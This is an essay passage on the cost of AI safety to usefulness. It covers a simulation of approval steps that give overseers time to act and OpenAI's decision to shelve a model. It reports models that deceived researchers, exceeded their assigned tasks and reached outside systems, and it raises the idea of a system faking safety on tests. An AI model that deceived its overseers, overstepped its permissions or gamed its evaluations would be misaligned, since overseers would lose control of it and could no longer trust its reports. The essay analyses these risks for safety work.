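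When a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed nine times (0.9/0.1). This ceiling depends on Luuk's definition of intelligence. A real superintelligence might think of hypotheses that no one else would, or invent a faster experiment, and the simulation doesn't allow for either.

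Luuk then added authorisation steps, so that the agents had to wait for approval at ten of the 100 points in the search. The table shows how many times as fast a highly intelligent agent was as one that chose almost at random.

| Type of work | Without authorisation steps | With authorisation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 77.2 | 18.0 |
| Physical | 82.4 | 42.8 |

Approval delays shrink a fast agent's advantage because waiting takes up a larger share of its time. If one agent needs 10 days for a task and another needs 770, adding 35 days of approvals to both raises the faster agent's total to 45 days and cuts its speed advantage from 77 times to about 18 times.

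For safety, the 45 days matter more than the ratio because overseers need enough time to notice a problem and stop it. Physical work gives them more time. In the simulation without authorisation steps, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time for physical work, but only 9.4 for digital work. If a unit were an hour, the physical work would take more than five weeks and the digital work about one working day.

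Luuk concedes that the proposal is weakest in purely digital work, where an AI can run many tests quickly and immediately use whatever it finds. It might transfer money or reconfigure a company's cloud computers before anybody could respond. Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or approval from several people before a critical action. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked entirely through software, so the weakness applies to a kind of failure that has already happened. Luuk also accepts that alignment is the only protection left if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical powers and a superintelligence can always find it, but doubts that this is true of every system.

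In the simulation, less intelligent agents take much longer in every scenario, which seems to support limiting intelligence too. Luuk replies that if a system improves itself very fast, its operators can't reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. This is a reasonable objection to weakening a system that is already running, but a government could instead forbid developers to train it. Luuk adds that a severely limited system would be less useful, and that somebody else would then build a stronger one. Competition threatens Luuk's own proposal as well, since customers want AI that can act without waiting for approval.

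Luuk's proposal gives up more usefulness for safety than it first appears to. Models would only give advice by default and would need explicit approval for any action they take themselves. The developer would keep all of the system's intelligence but lose much of its independence, which is a large part of what makes an agent valuable.

### The model OpenAI did not release

Safety concerns kept OpenAI from launching GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. It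 was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, on which the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The model also came with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI said might constrain some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

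Fixing the reported faults would have made the model more useful as well as safer. A company that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to lie about its work or open other applications without permission.

But this case doesn't show that a few weeks' delay was all OpenAI gave up for safety. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, so GPT-6.2 might have been better still without the safety work. The release also doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the faults rather than training the model to pass its tests. And a company willing to delay a release by weeks might not be willing to delay it by years.

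OpenAI had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that summer while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such a pause delays every product that depends on the training, but tests of a finished model's abilities don't measure that delay.

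### From present models to far more capable ones

Most of the measured safety costs come from models with between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are far behind the best systems of 2026. There is some evidence that the costs don't grow with size. When Sun and colleagues also applied their method to a model with 671 billion parameters, its score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38% to 73%, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that wider models and better training data can eliminate the alignment tax, but it infers this from measurements of how parts of a model interact, which don't directly show how well the model performs. Tice and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the effects of alignment pretraining change with scale.

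Even if developers can reach a given level of safety with less loss of usefulness, they will need a higher level for more dangerous systems. A chatbot that refuses 96% of harmful requests may be good enough when the other 4% lead to little harm. The same rate would be unacceptable for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one mistake, and gaining the last few percentage points may reduce usefulness the most.

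The tests may also become less informative. They mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or picks the better of two options. If a far more capable system recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass, the experiment would measure only how much usefulness is lost by making the system look safe. Making it actually safe could reduce its usefulness much more.

Far more capable systems could also bring a loss that present experiments don't measure. People can usually check what a 7-billion-parameter model produces, so the loss from making it safer is a few points on a test or some harmless requests refused. A superintelligence might design a medicine or a power plant that nobody understood well enough to approve. Cautious overseers would have to leave the design unused, even if it was safe and the system had no bad aims.
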